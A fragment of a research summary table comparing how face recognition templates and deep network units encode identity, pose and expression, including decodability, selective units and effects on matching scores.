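| Identity | No, only attributes that many people share | Yes, almost perfectly | Yes, both in template units and in the VGG-16 units of *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* | Yes for the template as a whole. Removing selective units lowered identification accuracy, but the study did not measure the FNMR |
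| Pose | No | Yes, to within about 7 to 12 degrees | Weak traces in template units, and clear tuning in networks trained on objects | Full profiles lower the cosine with other views of the same person. No test of a pose unit |
| Expression | In part, through 12 action units but no emotions | Yes, with 42 to 77% correct among seven expressions | Uncertain. Zhou and colleagues report selective map positions, but no selective channels | Changes the template less than a full profile does. No test of an expression unit |
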